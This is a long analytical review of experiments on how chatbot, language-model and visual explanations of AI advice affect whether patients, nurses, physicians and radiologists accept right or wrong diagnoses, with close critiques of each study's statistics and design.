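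The researchers collected ratings, written comments and chat logs. All but one participant commented that the chatbot made the explanations easier to understand. Between the first task and the last, the average rating for understandability rose from 3.77 to 4.05, and the average for trust rose from 3.37 to 3.88. But there was no comparison group, so the ratings may have risen because participants were getting used to the system. The researchers also excluded people who asked very few questions or strayed from the suggested ones, and these people may have had the least use for a chatbot.

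Samimi and colleagues also gave participants scientific evidence about each risk factor, with references the researchers had checked by hand. They conclude that this evidence calibrated trust. Calibrated trust would be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, but the study shows only that trust rose. One participant took the references as a sign that the AI's decision was "not generated by the AI system in error", but a paper showing that glucose matters for diabetes can't show that the model scored a particular patient correctly.

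A chart comparing two ranges has a similar problem. For each important feature, it shows an "AI-observed range" beside the range in the medical literature, and 17 participants said that the overlap gave them more confidence. The AI-observed range is the middle half of the values among patients whom the model put in the same class, so it doesn't show how the model uses the feature. The researchers had also tried a wider band and chose the middle half partly because it agreed well with the medical ranges, so some of the overlap that reassured participants came from that choice.

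### Computed replies and free text

Replies that a program fills in from computed results tend to be stiff, and they cover only questions the designers anticipated. A language model can answer almost anything and adapt its answers to the conversation, but nothing ensures that each statement is based on a calculation. The diabetes interface shows both kinds of reply in the same chat panel, so a nurse could easily give a remark by Claude the same weight as a probability from the risk model.

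*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, compared the original template replies at 20 moments in earlier conversations about loan and diabetes predictions with new replies from a GPT model instructed to use only the information provided. Twenty people, some AI experts and some laypeople, rated both and found the GPT replies more coherent, plausible and useful. The experts judged the GPT replies less factually correct than the templates, while the laypeople judged them more correct.

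This result would make sense if lay readers mistake fluency for accuracy. But the raters barely agreed with each other about which replies were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues used only the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement can look low when nearly every reply gets a similar score, so these figures may overstate the raters' confusion. Still, the raters could see the underlying explanation, which a health worker in a clinic often could not. A better way to find out which replies were correct would be to compare each statement with the computed figures, as researchers now do for prose written from SHAP values.

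### Where a wrong answer gets in

Newer systems let a language model choose among many tools and then write up what they return. In *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025), the user's question goes to three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each with a different degree of randomness. Each copy proposes a plan, which is an ordered list of tools to run, and a further step merges the three plans. The user can edit the merged plan before ECHO runs it. ECHO leaves more room for error than TalkToModel does, but it has several features meant to catch mistakes.

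The system may misread the question. For example, if the nurse asks about lowering glucose by 20, it may set glucose to 20. TalkToModel repeats the condition in its reply. ECHO shows the values it is about to give the model, with blanks for any the user left out. Both safeguards depend on the user reading them.

The chatbot may also choose the wrong tool. When Vanbrabant and colleagues asked ECHO why a fictional patient was at risk of heart disease, only one of the three proposed plans would have led to a correct answer, and the merged plan happened to match it. Users can repair a bad plan, but a nurse is unlikely to know whether she needs a tool called "XAI Get Tree Structure". The diabetes interface can make a similar mistake without showing the user a plan. If a question about the model is worded unusually, the interface may send it to Claude, which works from the text it has received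 and doesn't run the model.

TalkToModel rarely gives wrong numbers if the command is right, because a program copies each result into the reply. In ECHO, a language model writes both the code that searches the data and the final answer. If the code crashes, ECHO tries again using the error message. It doesn't retry if the code runs but calculates the wrong thing, although the user can open each tool's output and check it.

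The hardest error to notice is a medical explanation that has nothing to do with the model. Vanbrabant and colleagues built a decision tree for heart disease and invented a patient, Bob, whom the tree classified as at risk. They asked ECHO how Bob could improve the prediction. ECHO looked up the tree and the patient data, then advised him to lower his cholesterol, improve his blood pressure and exercise more. But the tree doesn't use cholesterol, and the researchers had designed Bob's record so that raising his blood pressure slightly, to 110, would reverse the prediction.

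An answer faithful to the model would have sounded like bad medical advice, which might have led a doctor to ask what was wrong with the model. ECHO's sensible advice hid the problem. Earlier in the same conversation, ECHO had attributed Bob's risk mainly to his age and cholesterol, which the paper reports as correct. ECHO had called the right tool in both cases, so better planning would not have helped. A user who opened the tree could have spotted the mistake, but the researchers ran their examples without human intervention and have not yet tested ECHO with users. TalkToModel's templates prevent this kind of unfaithful explanation.

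### Nobody had to catch a wrong prediction

None of these studies tested whether users could tell when the model was wrong. One question required TalkToModel's participants to count the model's errors, but they only needed to obtain the number and never decided whether to accept a prediction about a patient. The model in the diabetes interface was right on 73.3% of test cases, so participants may well have seen some wrong predictions, but the study does not report whether they noticed. Without decisions on such cases, RAIR and RSR can't be calculated, and the results can't show whether participants relied on the model appropriately. The loan experiment did include wrong advice, and the group using the GPT-4 agent, which also drew on computed explanations, had the lowest RSR.

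TalkToModel does have a command that might help. It fits a small decision tree to the model's errors and reports where they cluster. In one example, the model was wrong about 62.3% of 53 patients over 30 who had a BMI above 26.95, glucose of 125 or less and family-history scores in a certain range. A nurse whose patient fits that description has good reason to doubt the prediction. While designing their interface, Samimi and colleagues showed two nurses a chart of common mistakes. The nurses understood it but questioned its clinical relevance, and the final version does not include it.

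## Skin diagnosis by the public, medical students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how people respond when the model is wrong, which the diabetes studies had left out. They showed photographs of skin conditions to 623 members of the public, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians, with advice from an AI that was right about four times in five.

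When the AI was right, lay people improved more if a language model explained the answer than if they saw the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made them do worse. The physicians' accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues concluded that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. But without help the physicians had ranked the right disease first for only 11.5% of the images, so bad advice could not have lowered their scores much.

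*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results for lay people as the December 2025 preprint: a gain of about 13% with right advice and a loss of about 21% with wrong advice. The more detailed figures come from the preprint.

### Two tasks and four kinds of help

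Each participant from the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule (a checklist covering a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time) and practised on two examples.

The physicians and students also saw 12 photographs, but had the much harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each. The analysis focused on four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can resemble eczema. "Top-1" accuracy is how often the first diagnosis was right, and "top-3" accuracy is how often any of the three was. Participants had only the photograph, without the patient's age, history or a physical examination, which is far less information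 than a doctor normally has.

The advice came from image classifiers that the researchers had trained for the purpose. They assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of help:

- Bare prediction. Participants saw the classifier's diagnosis and how confident it was.
- Heat map. A method called GradCAM coloured the parts of the photograph that had most affected the classifier's output.
- Similar images. Participants saw three photographs from the training data that the classifier represented in much the same way as the new one.
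- Language-model explanation. Participants read a few bullet points giving reasons for the diagnosis.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the "human-first" groups, participants diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's output and decided again. In the "AI-first" groups, they saw the output with the image, made a decision, and then reviewed it with the output hidden. Only the human-first groups show how the advice changed people's answers, because they recorded an answer before seeing it.

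The researchers chose the images so that the AI would reach a set level of accuracy. The AI shown to the public was right on ten of the 12 images, close to its performance in testing. The physicians' AI was right on 79.2% of the images they saw, but in testing the classifier had averaged only 47.8% across the four main diseases. The physicians therefore received much more reliable advice than the same classifier would give in a clinic.

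### GPT-4V gave reasons for another system's answer

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers sent it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis. They asked for short bullet points based on the image, told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and gave it no option to disagree.

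GPT-4V was therefore given the classifier's diagnosis but no information about how the classifier had reached it. The chatbot in the invented bank at least had SHAP values to put into words, whereas GPT-4V had to find features in the photograph that supported the diagnosis. Any match between its reasons and what had driven the classifier would be luck, so the text may have been plausible, but there was no reason to expect it to be faithful. If the classifier misdiagnosed a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V was still supposed to give reasons for diagnosing melanoma.

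The prompt for lay readers also told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, which participants had just learned. They therefore read the kind of reasons they had been taught to look for, which could have made the text more convincing than an explanation in unfamiliar terms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

Participants could not reply to GPT-4V or question it, so the experiment tests natural-language explanations only as fixed text. A real conversation might have produced different results. For example, a suspicious user could have asked what counted against the diagnosis.

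### Lay people moved further towards the AI, right or wrong

The public got 69.7% of the images right without help and 75.8% with help of any kind. For the human-first groups, the table shows the change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points, with the bare prediction and with the language-model explanations.

| | Bare prediction | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 images) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
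| AI wrong (2 images) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

Heat maps and similar images produced intermediate gains overall, of 5.4 and 6.3 points. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 83%, so even the group with language-model explanations did worse than the AI alone.

The explanations made both effects about one and a half times as large. As in the loan experiment, that pattern points to persuasion.

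The losses look worse than the gains partly because lay people started with more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose they were right 70% of the time on both kinds of image before seeing the advice. When the AI was right, they initially disagreed with it on 30% of images, and a gain of 13.4 points means that they switched to its answer on about 45% of those. When it was wrong, they disagreed on 70% of images and switched on about 30% of those. On these assumptions, RAIR would be roughly 0.45 with language-model explanations and 0.29 with the bare prediction, while RSR would be 0.70 and 0.79. The explanations made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice, though they were still somewhat more likely to accept good advice than bad.

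The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between language-model explanations and the bare prediction, either when the AI was right (p = 0.183) or when it was wrong (p = 0.108). However, the gap between the effect of right advice and the effect of wrong advice was significantly wider with the explanations, by 11.3 points (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that people's accuracy depended more on the AI when they read GPT-4V's reasons, but it doesn't establish how much the reasons changed accuracy in either situation.

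Three medical experts also rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from the language model's text than from similar images, and about 11 more than from a heat map. When the explanation was good, there was no significant difference. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's estimates are in the same direction but are too imprecise to establish this. They give some support to the weaker claim that lay readers can't be relied on to mark down a bad explanation written in fluent prose.

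### When the explanations would be worth having

Since the explanations increase both the gains and the losses, whether they help on average depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be that proportion. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, language-model explanations would beat the bare prediction when

$$13.4p - 21.1(1-p) > 8.6p - 14.6(1-p)$$

This simplifies to 4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above about 58%. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped overall.

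On the same assumption, advice with language-model explanations gives lay people better results than no advice only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time, and the bare prediction does so only above 63%. An AI that was right 58% of the time would therefore not be worth using. On average, lay people do best with the explanations if the AI's accuracy is above 61% and with no advice if it is lower, so the bare prediction is not the best option at any level of accuracy.

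This calculation assumes that the effects would stay the same, but they probably would not, because people who kept noticing mistakes might stop listening to the AI. The differences of 4.8 and 6.5 points are also uncertain, so the true threshold could easily be quite different from 58%.

The biggest weakness is that average accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole may leave a cancer untreated, while the opposite error may lead to an unnecessary appointment. Suppose an error caused by wrong advice does, on average, *k* times as much harm as an error corrected by right advice would have done. If the AI is right on ten of 12 images, the explanations are better than the bare prediction only if *k* is less than about 3.7. Not every error caused by wrong advice is a missed cancer, but it would not take many missed cancers to push *k* above that.

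Across all four kinds of help, the public's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a change indistinguishable from zero. The AI reduced false alarms but did not measurably help people find cancers. Half the moles in the experiment were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people worry about at home. Because most worrying moles are harmless, an app that mainly reassures people could still be valuable. But its makers would need to know how often a persuasive explanation reassured someone who did have cancer, and the overall accuracy figure does not show that.

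### Physicians gained least from the language model

The physicians' top-1 accuracy rose from 11.5% to 32.9% with AI help, and their top-3 accuracy rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. They gained least from the language model's explanations, which raised top-1 accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the prediction alone.

Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. Their average was highest in that condition, but adding explanations lowered it by only 8.1 points, which was not significant (p = 0.268), and the confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of about 21 points to an advantage of about 4. The data show no sign that GPT-4V's explanations persuaded physicians as they persuaded the public. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the explanations gained 10 points less than those who saw only the prediction, although this difference was not significant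 either (p = 0.105).

Under-reliance seems to have been the physicians' bigger problem. The AI was right on 79% of the images, yet physicians who had seen its answer put the right disease first only a third of the time. Top-3 accuracy rose much more than first-choice accuracy, which suggests that many of them kept their own diagnosis first and added the AI's below it. That might be sensible in a clinic, since a doctor who lists a second possibility can test for it. But a study that counts only first diagnoses will find that physicians reject a lot of advice, both good and bad.

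Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had language-model explanations. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.084). With the explanations, the correlation was 0.494, a significant difference (p = 0.018). If this holds up, it would be useful, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about its answers, but they did not test this.

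A correlation shows only that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, and all of them could still have been far too confident. Physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points with the language-model explanations, the largest increase with any kind of help, although their accuracy improved least.

### How much the physicians had to lose

Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Depending on the kind of help, their accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.1 points, and none of these changes was significant. The abstract describes experienced physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", but the results show a benefit only when the AI was right.

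The physicians' unaided accuracy had been very low, at 11.5% overall. A physician can lose accuracy only by giving up a right answer, and few of them had one. Suppose their unaided accuracy was also 11.5% on the images that the AI got wrong, and that each physician saw about two such images. Each would then have had an average of 0.23 right answers to lose. If the 153 physicians were spread evenly over the eight groups, about 19 of them saw the language-model explanations after deciding alone, and those 19 would have had four or five right answers to lose in total. The lay people in the corresponding group would have had more than a hundred.

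An RSR based on four or five decisions could not distinguish physicians who usually keep their own answer from those who usually change it. The physicians may well have been resilient, but the accuracy figures provide almost no evidence of it.

Accuracy also misses cases where a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another that the AI suggested. For example, a physician might think a rash is psoriasis and switch to Lyme disease because the AI says so, when the patient actually has pityriasis rosea. Accuracy does not change, but the patient may now get antibiotics for an infection they don't have. The public's task did not have this problem because it had only two options, so whenever the AI was wrong, a wrong answer always matched the AI's. A better measure for the physicians would be how often their final diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong.

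Physicians and medical students did the same hard task, which removes one difficulty in comparing them. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They call people "deferential" if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005).

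This measure has the same weakness, however, because it doesn't separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both misclassified images wrong, and Xu and colleagues would then count that physician as deferential. If the students also ignored the AI and were right 8% of the time, 85% of them would count as deferential, about six points more than the physicians. A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce the reported gap on its own.

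In the preprint, deference did not fall steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI states that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The deferential share was 16.4 points lower among people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience than among those with one to three years. It was 4.0 points lower among those with five to ten years and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20, but neither of these differences was significant.

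There is also some doubt about who the physicians were. The researchers recruited them online, through hospital networks and medical platforms, and at least one of the 153 gave an age under 18, which may have been a mistake on the form. A few such cases would not change the averages much, but they could matter where the results depend on so few right answers.

A better test would use doctors who are usually right without help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* comes closer, as it had 76 dermatologists judge skin lesions with help from AI. Their accuracy, averaged over cases with and without melanoma, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of the 76 improved and 20 got worse. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found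 that explanations in terms familiar to dermatologists increased both their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Explanations can evidently help specialists a little, but these averages don't show whether the dermatologists got better at spotting bad advice. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that AI has misled medical experts in other studies, and radiologists in particular have followed wrong suggestions.

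### Are some people more deferential than others?

Xu and colleagues also treat deference as an individual trait. Among the public, deferential participants were right on 65.8% of images before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Among physicians, the adjusted difference was 19.4 points. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Zewe repeats the claim that the most deferential users performed worst without AI.

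The claim may be true, but the definition of deference almost guarantees this result. Physicians were counted as deferring unless they got at least one image right when the AI was wrong. Most would have done so by keeping a right answer they already had, and one right answer out of 12 adds 8.3 percentage points to a physician's initial score. Physicians with more right answers at the start were also more likely to have one on the images the AI got wrong. The researchers could have avoided this by measuring skill on one set of images and deference on another.

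The questionnaires provide more independent evidence. Physicians and students answered three short reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf of bread after 40 days. Many people say it covered half the loaf after 20 days, but the answer is 39. Among the physicians, each additional problem answered correctly was associated with a deferential share 6.8 percentage points lower (p = 0.004). People who check their first thought may also check the AI's answer. Or the physicians who scored higher may just have taken the whole study more seriously, and so done better on both the reasoning problems and the images.

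If deference does vary reliably between people, a system could adapt to it. Xu and colleagues propose asking highly deferential users how confident they are before they settle on a diagnosis, or getting a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion has substantially changed someone's mind. But those users would be hard to identify. Twelve images with two errors are too few to classify one person, as the researchers admit, and a hospital would rarely know at the time which of the AI's answers were wrong.

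### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer you encounter, even when later evidence should move you away from it. A doctor who hears "Lyme disease" before looking at a rash may look for the ring it often causes and pay less attention to other features. If she examines the rash first, she can compare the suggestion with her own description. An explanation could strengthen anchoring by telling her which features to look for.

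In the experiment, seeing the AI first did not change people's final accuracy. The difference between the two orders was half a point for the public (p = 0.650) and two points for physicians (p = 0.572). This doesn't rule out anchoring, because when an AI is usually right, people who stick more closely to its answers gain on most images and lose on a few, and the two effects can cancel out.

Xu and colleagues therefore looked at deference. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was about 8 points higher when the AI came first, but after adjustment the difference was not significant for any of the four kinds of help. Among physicians, the share increased most with language-model explanations, by 19 points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance and quotes Xu as saying explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference".

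The 19-point rise is not significant either. After adjustment it is 12.1 points (p = 0.150), with a confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 29. With around 19 physicians in each group, a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. With the prediction alone, the order made almost no difference to physicians, which would fit the idea that the explanation provides the anchor, but the researchers' test of whether order mattered more with explanations than without them was not significant (p = 0.306). The doubts about the deference measure apply here too.

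Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The experiment did not establish that this order reduces deference, so the evidence is not clear, but there are still good reasons to try it. Final accuracy was similar, so people probably did not lose much by sticking to their first answers, although for physicians the confidence interval still allows a loss of up to 9 points. The practical drawback is that recording a diagnosis for every patient takes extra time.

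Recording the initial diagnosis would also let a hospital measure RAIR and RSR in daily practice. The hospital could identify the cases in which the AI changed a doctor's mind and, once biopsies or follow-up visits had settled the diagnosis, count how often the change was for the better.

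## Doctors reading chest X-rays and mammograms with AI advice

The skin experiment left open whether doctors resist bad advice, because its physicians gave so few correct answers even without it. Radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays) are a better test because this is part of their job. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when an AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions came with no explanation, so the radiologists could check them only against the image.

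Experiments that added explanations to AI advice have produced conflicting results. In one, written explanations made doctors and medical students too ready to accept an AI's reading of chest X-rays. In another, radiologists diagnosed scans more accurately when GPT-4 set out its reasoning. The two experiments had different readers and tasks. GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it set out its reasoning, which probably explains part of the radiologists' improvement.

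### Wrong suggestions with no explanation

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers supplied the "AI" suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most among the less experienced radiologists. Correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from about 81% to 25% in the middle group.

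These figures compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Right suggestions probably helped with some images, such as when a radiologist was hesitating between neighbouring categories. The harm from wrong suggestions may therefore be smaller than the 37-point gap among the most experienced readers. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits.

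A later experiment found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

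The results may differ because the aneurysm software marked a spot on the scan, which an expert could look at and dismiss, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't point to a particular place. But if the nine readers were split evenly, each group had only three people, so the three very experienced readers may just have happened to be careful.

Doctors may change an answer after seeing AI advice because they notice something they missed, not only because they defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) who changed a rating cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only how confident they were, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

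### A box on the X-ray or a typical example

If marking a spot helps experts check advice, the form of an explanation should affect how doctors use the advice. An experiment compared two forms with 220 American physicians, 132 in radiology and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the 220 were residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI called ChestAId, which was right on six and wrong on two.

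Half of the design used "local" explanations, in which a box marked the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other half used "global" explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds by hand.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
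| Correct diagnoses, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong. Each physician received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in those cases.

Six of the AI's eight suggestions were right, so a physician who accepted them all would have scored 75%. The physicians' overall scores work out to about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. The boxes therefore brought physicians up to the AI's level but hardly beyond it, although most of the physicians were specialists in reading such images.

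The researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice divided by how long the physician spent considering it. Physicians shown boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as reliance without verification. That may be what happened when the advice was wrong, but a box can also make verification quicker, since a small fracture is easier to confirm when you know which rib to look at. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with a typical example.

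The benefit of boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if that confidence was high, while radiologists did better with them only if it was low. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

### Written explanations for non-specialists

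Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include advice without an explanation, and compared it with advice explained by text, a heat map or both. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose people they expected to know enough to disagree with the AI, but not so much that they would ignore it.

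Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each kind of help. The AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the predictions. The researchers picked the images so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

The heat maps came from GradCAM, the method used in the skin experiment. The text came from a component trained on explanations from real radiology reports, which describe where a finding is, how large or severe it is, and how certain the radiologist was. This component received the predicted finding and the features that the classifier had extracted from the image. Its text therefore depended more on the classifier than GPT-4V's did in the skin experiment, but the component still wrote it to fit a prediction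 the classifier had already made.

Text explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. Kayser and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. One possible reason is that readers have cause to look again when the text names one place in the lung and the heat map highlights another.

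Three radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its clinical content was correct. This is different from faithfulness to the model, and also from whether the prediction was right. For example, a text might correctly describe a hazy patch in the lung but put it down to bleeding when the patient has pneumonia. The effect on readers depended on the combination:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
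|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Readers accept the right answer | Readers are misled into agreeing |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Readers doubt the right answer | Readers notice the mistake |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly. Participants who saw the explanation tended to agree with the AI. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and its poor explanations helped participants spot the error.

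Developers can do harm by making explanations more accurate without also improving the predictions. More of the AI's mistakes would then come with an accurate description of the X-ray, and doctors would have less to warn them. The best explanation for catching errors would be visibly wrong whenever the prediction was wrong.

The researchers chose the images so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. A real system might have a different mix, which could change how much text explanations help or harm overall. Their text generator was a small system trained only for this task, and later experiments have used general-purpose language models.

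### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

Specialists may be better able to use explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, published in December 2024, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw only the AI's output achieved a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those who also saw visual explanations (p = 0.010). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images identified and the share of healthy images cleared. Both groups identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the explanations must have helped by reducing false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of healthy images without explanations and 77% with them.

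Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers on that study, then worked on a test of written explanations, with data from late 2025. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing the diagnosis freely. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

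- A single diagnosis, with no explanation or a very brief one.
- A differential diagnosis, listing the five most likely conditions in order with a short justification for each.
- Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis, known as a chain of thought.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in each format, how much more accurate radiologists with its advice were than those working alone, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the differential diagnosis, the last two rows count only the first condition listed.

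| | Single diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant (p = 0.001). It was 7.2 points larger than the gain with a single diagnosis (p = 0.040), but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics (p = 0.081).

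Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. The last row of the table gives this some support when they are compared with radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis, but none when they are compared with those who saw a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed GPT-4 in 30% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

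Part of the 7.2-point advantage also comes from GPT-4's own accuracy. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one extra correct diagnosis could have added up to 4.5 points to their accuracy. It would have added less if many of them already knew the answer.

The researchers checked for this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with a single diagnosis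 and 77.6% alone. These percentages match what only eight cases would give, so the second check could easily have missed a real effect. It also leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most, as the researchers point out.

The poor result with the differential diagnosis is surprising, since doctors are trained to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people are less likely to think of a sixth. The differential diagnosis was also the longest format, averaging 209 words against 189 for the reasoning, which shows that more text doesn't by itself make doctors more critical. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to believe than others.

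### Why the results conflict

| | Readers | How often the AI was wrong | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 30% | The image only |
| Boxes or typical examples | Radiologists and other physicians, mostly residents | 25% | A marked area, or a similar X-ray |
| Kayser and colleagues | Students and non-specialist doctors | 30% | Described findings, a heat map, or both |
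| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 20–35%, depending on format | Reasoning about the scan and the patient's history |

The AI's error rate was similar in both experiments, so it explains little of their conflicting results on written explanations. A more important difference is whether the error rate stayed the same when the explanation changed. Kayser and colleagues used one classifier throughout, so any difference between advice with a written explanation and advice alone came from the explanation or from chance. In the GPT-4 experiment, changing the format changed both the explanation and the quality of the advice.

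The readers' expertise is another likely cause. Only someone who can recognise fluid on an X-ray can check the claim that there is fluid at the base of the left lung. If the claim is wrong, a radiologist might notice, while a student would assume she had missed the fluid. Neither experiment tested this, because neither gave the same text to specialists and non-specialists.

The explanations in both experiments referred to what was on the image, so the presence of checkable findings doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Step-by-step reasoning may still give a reader more chances to find a mistake, because she can disagree with any step. But a doctor can check each finding and still miss an error in how the AI combined them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study about working out how far a cancer has spread, radiologists said that explanations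 pointing to individual lesions let them catch mistakes about those lesions, but not mistakes in how the AI determined the stage from them.

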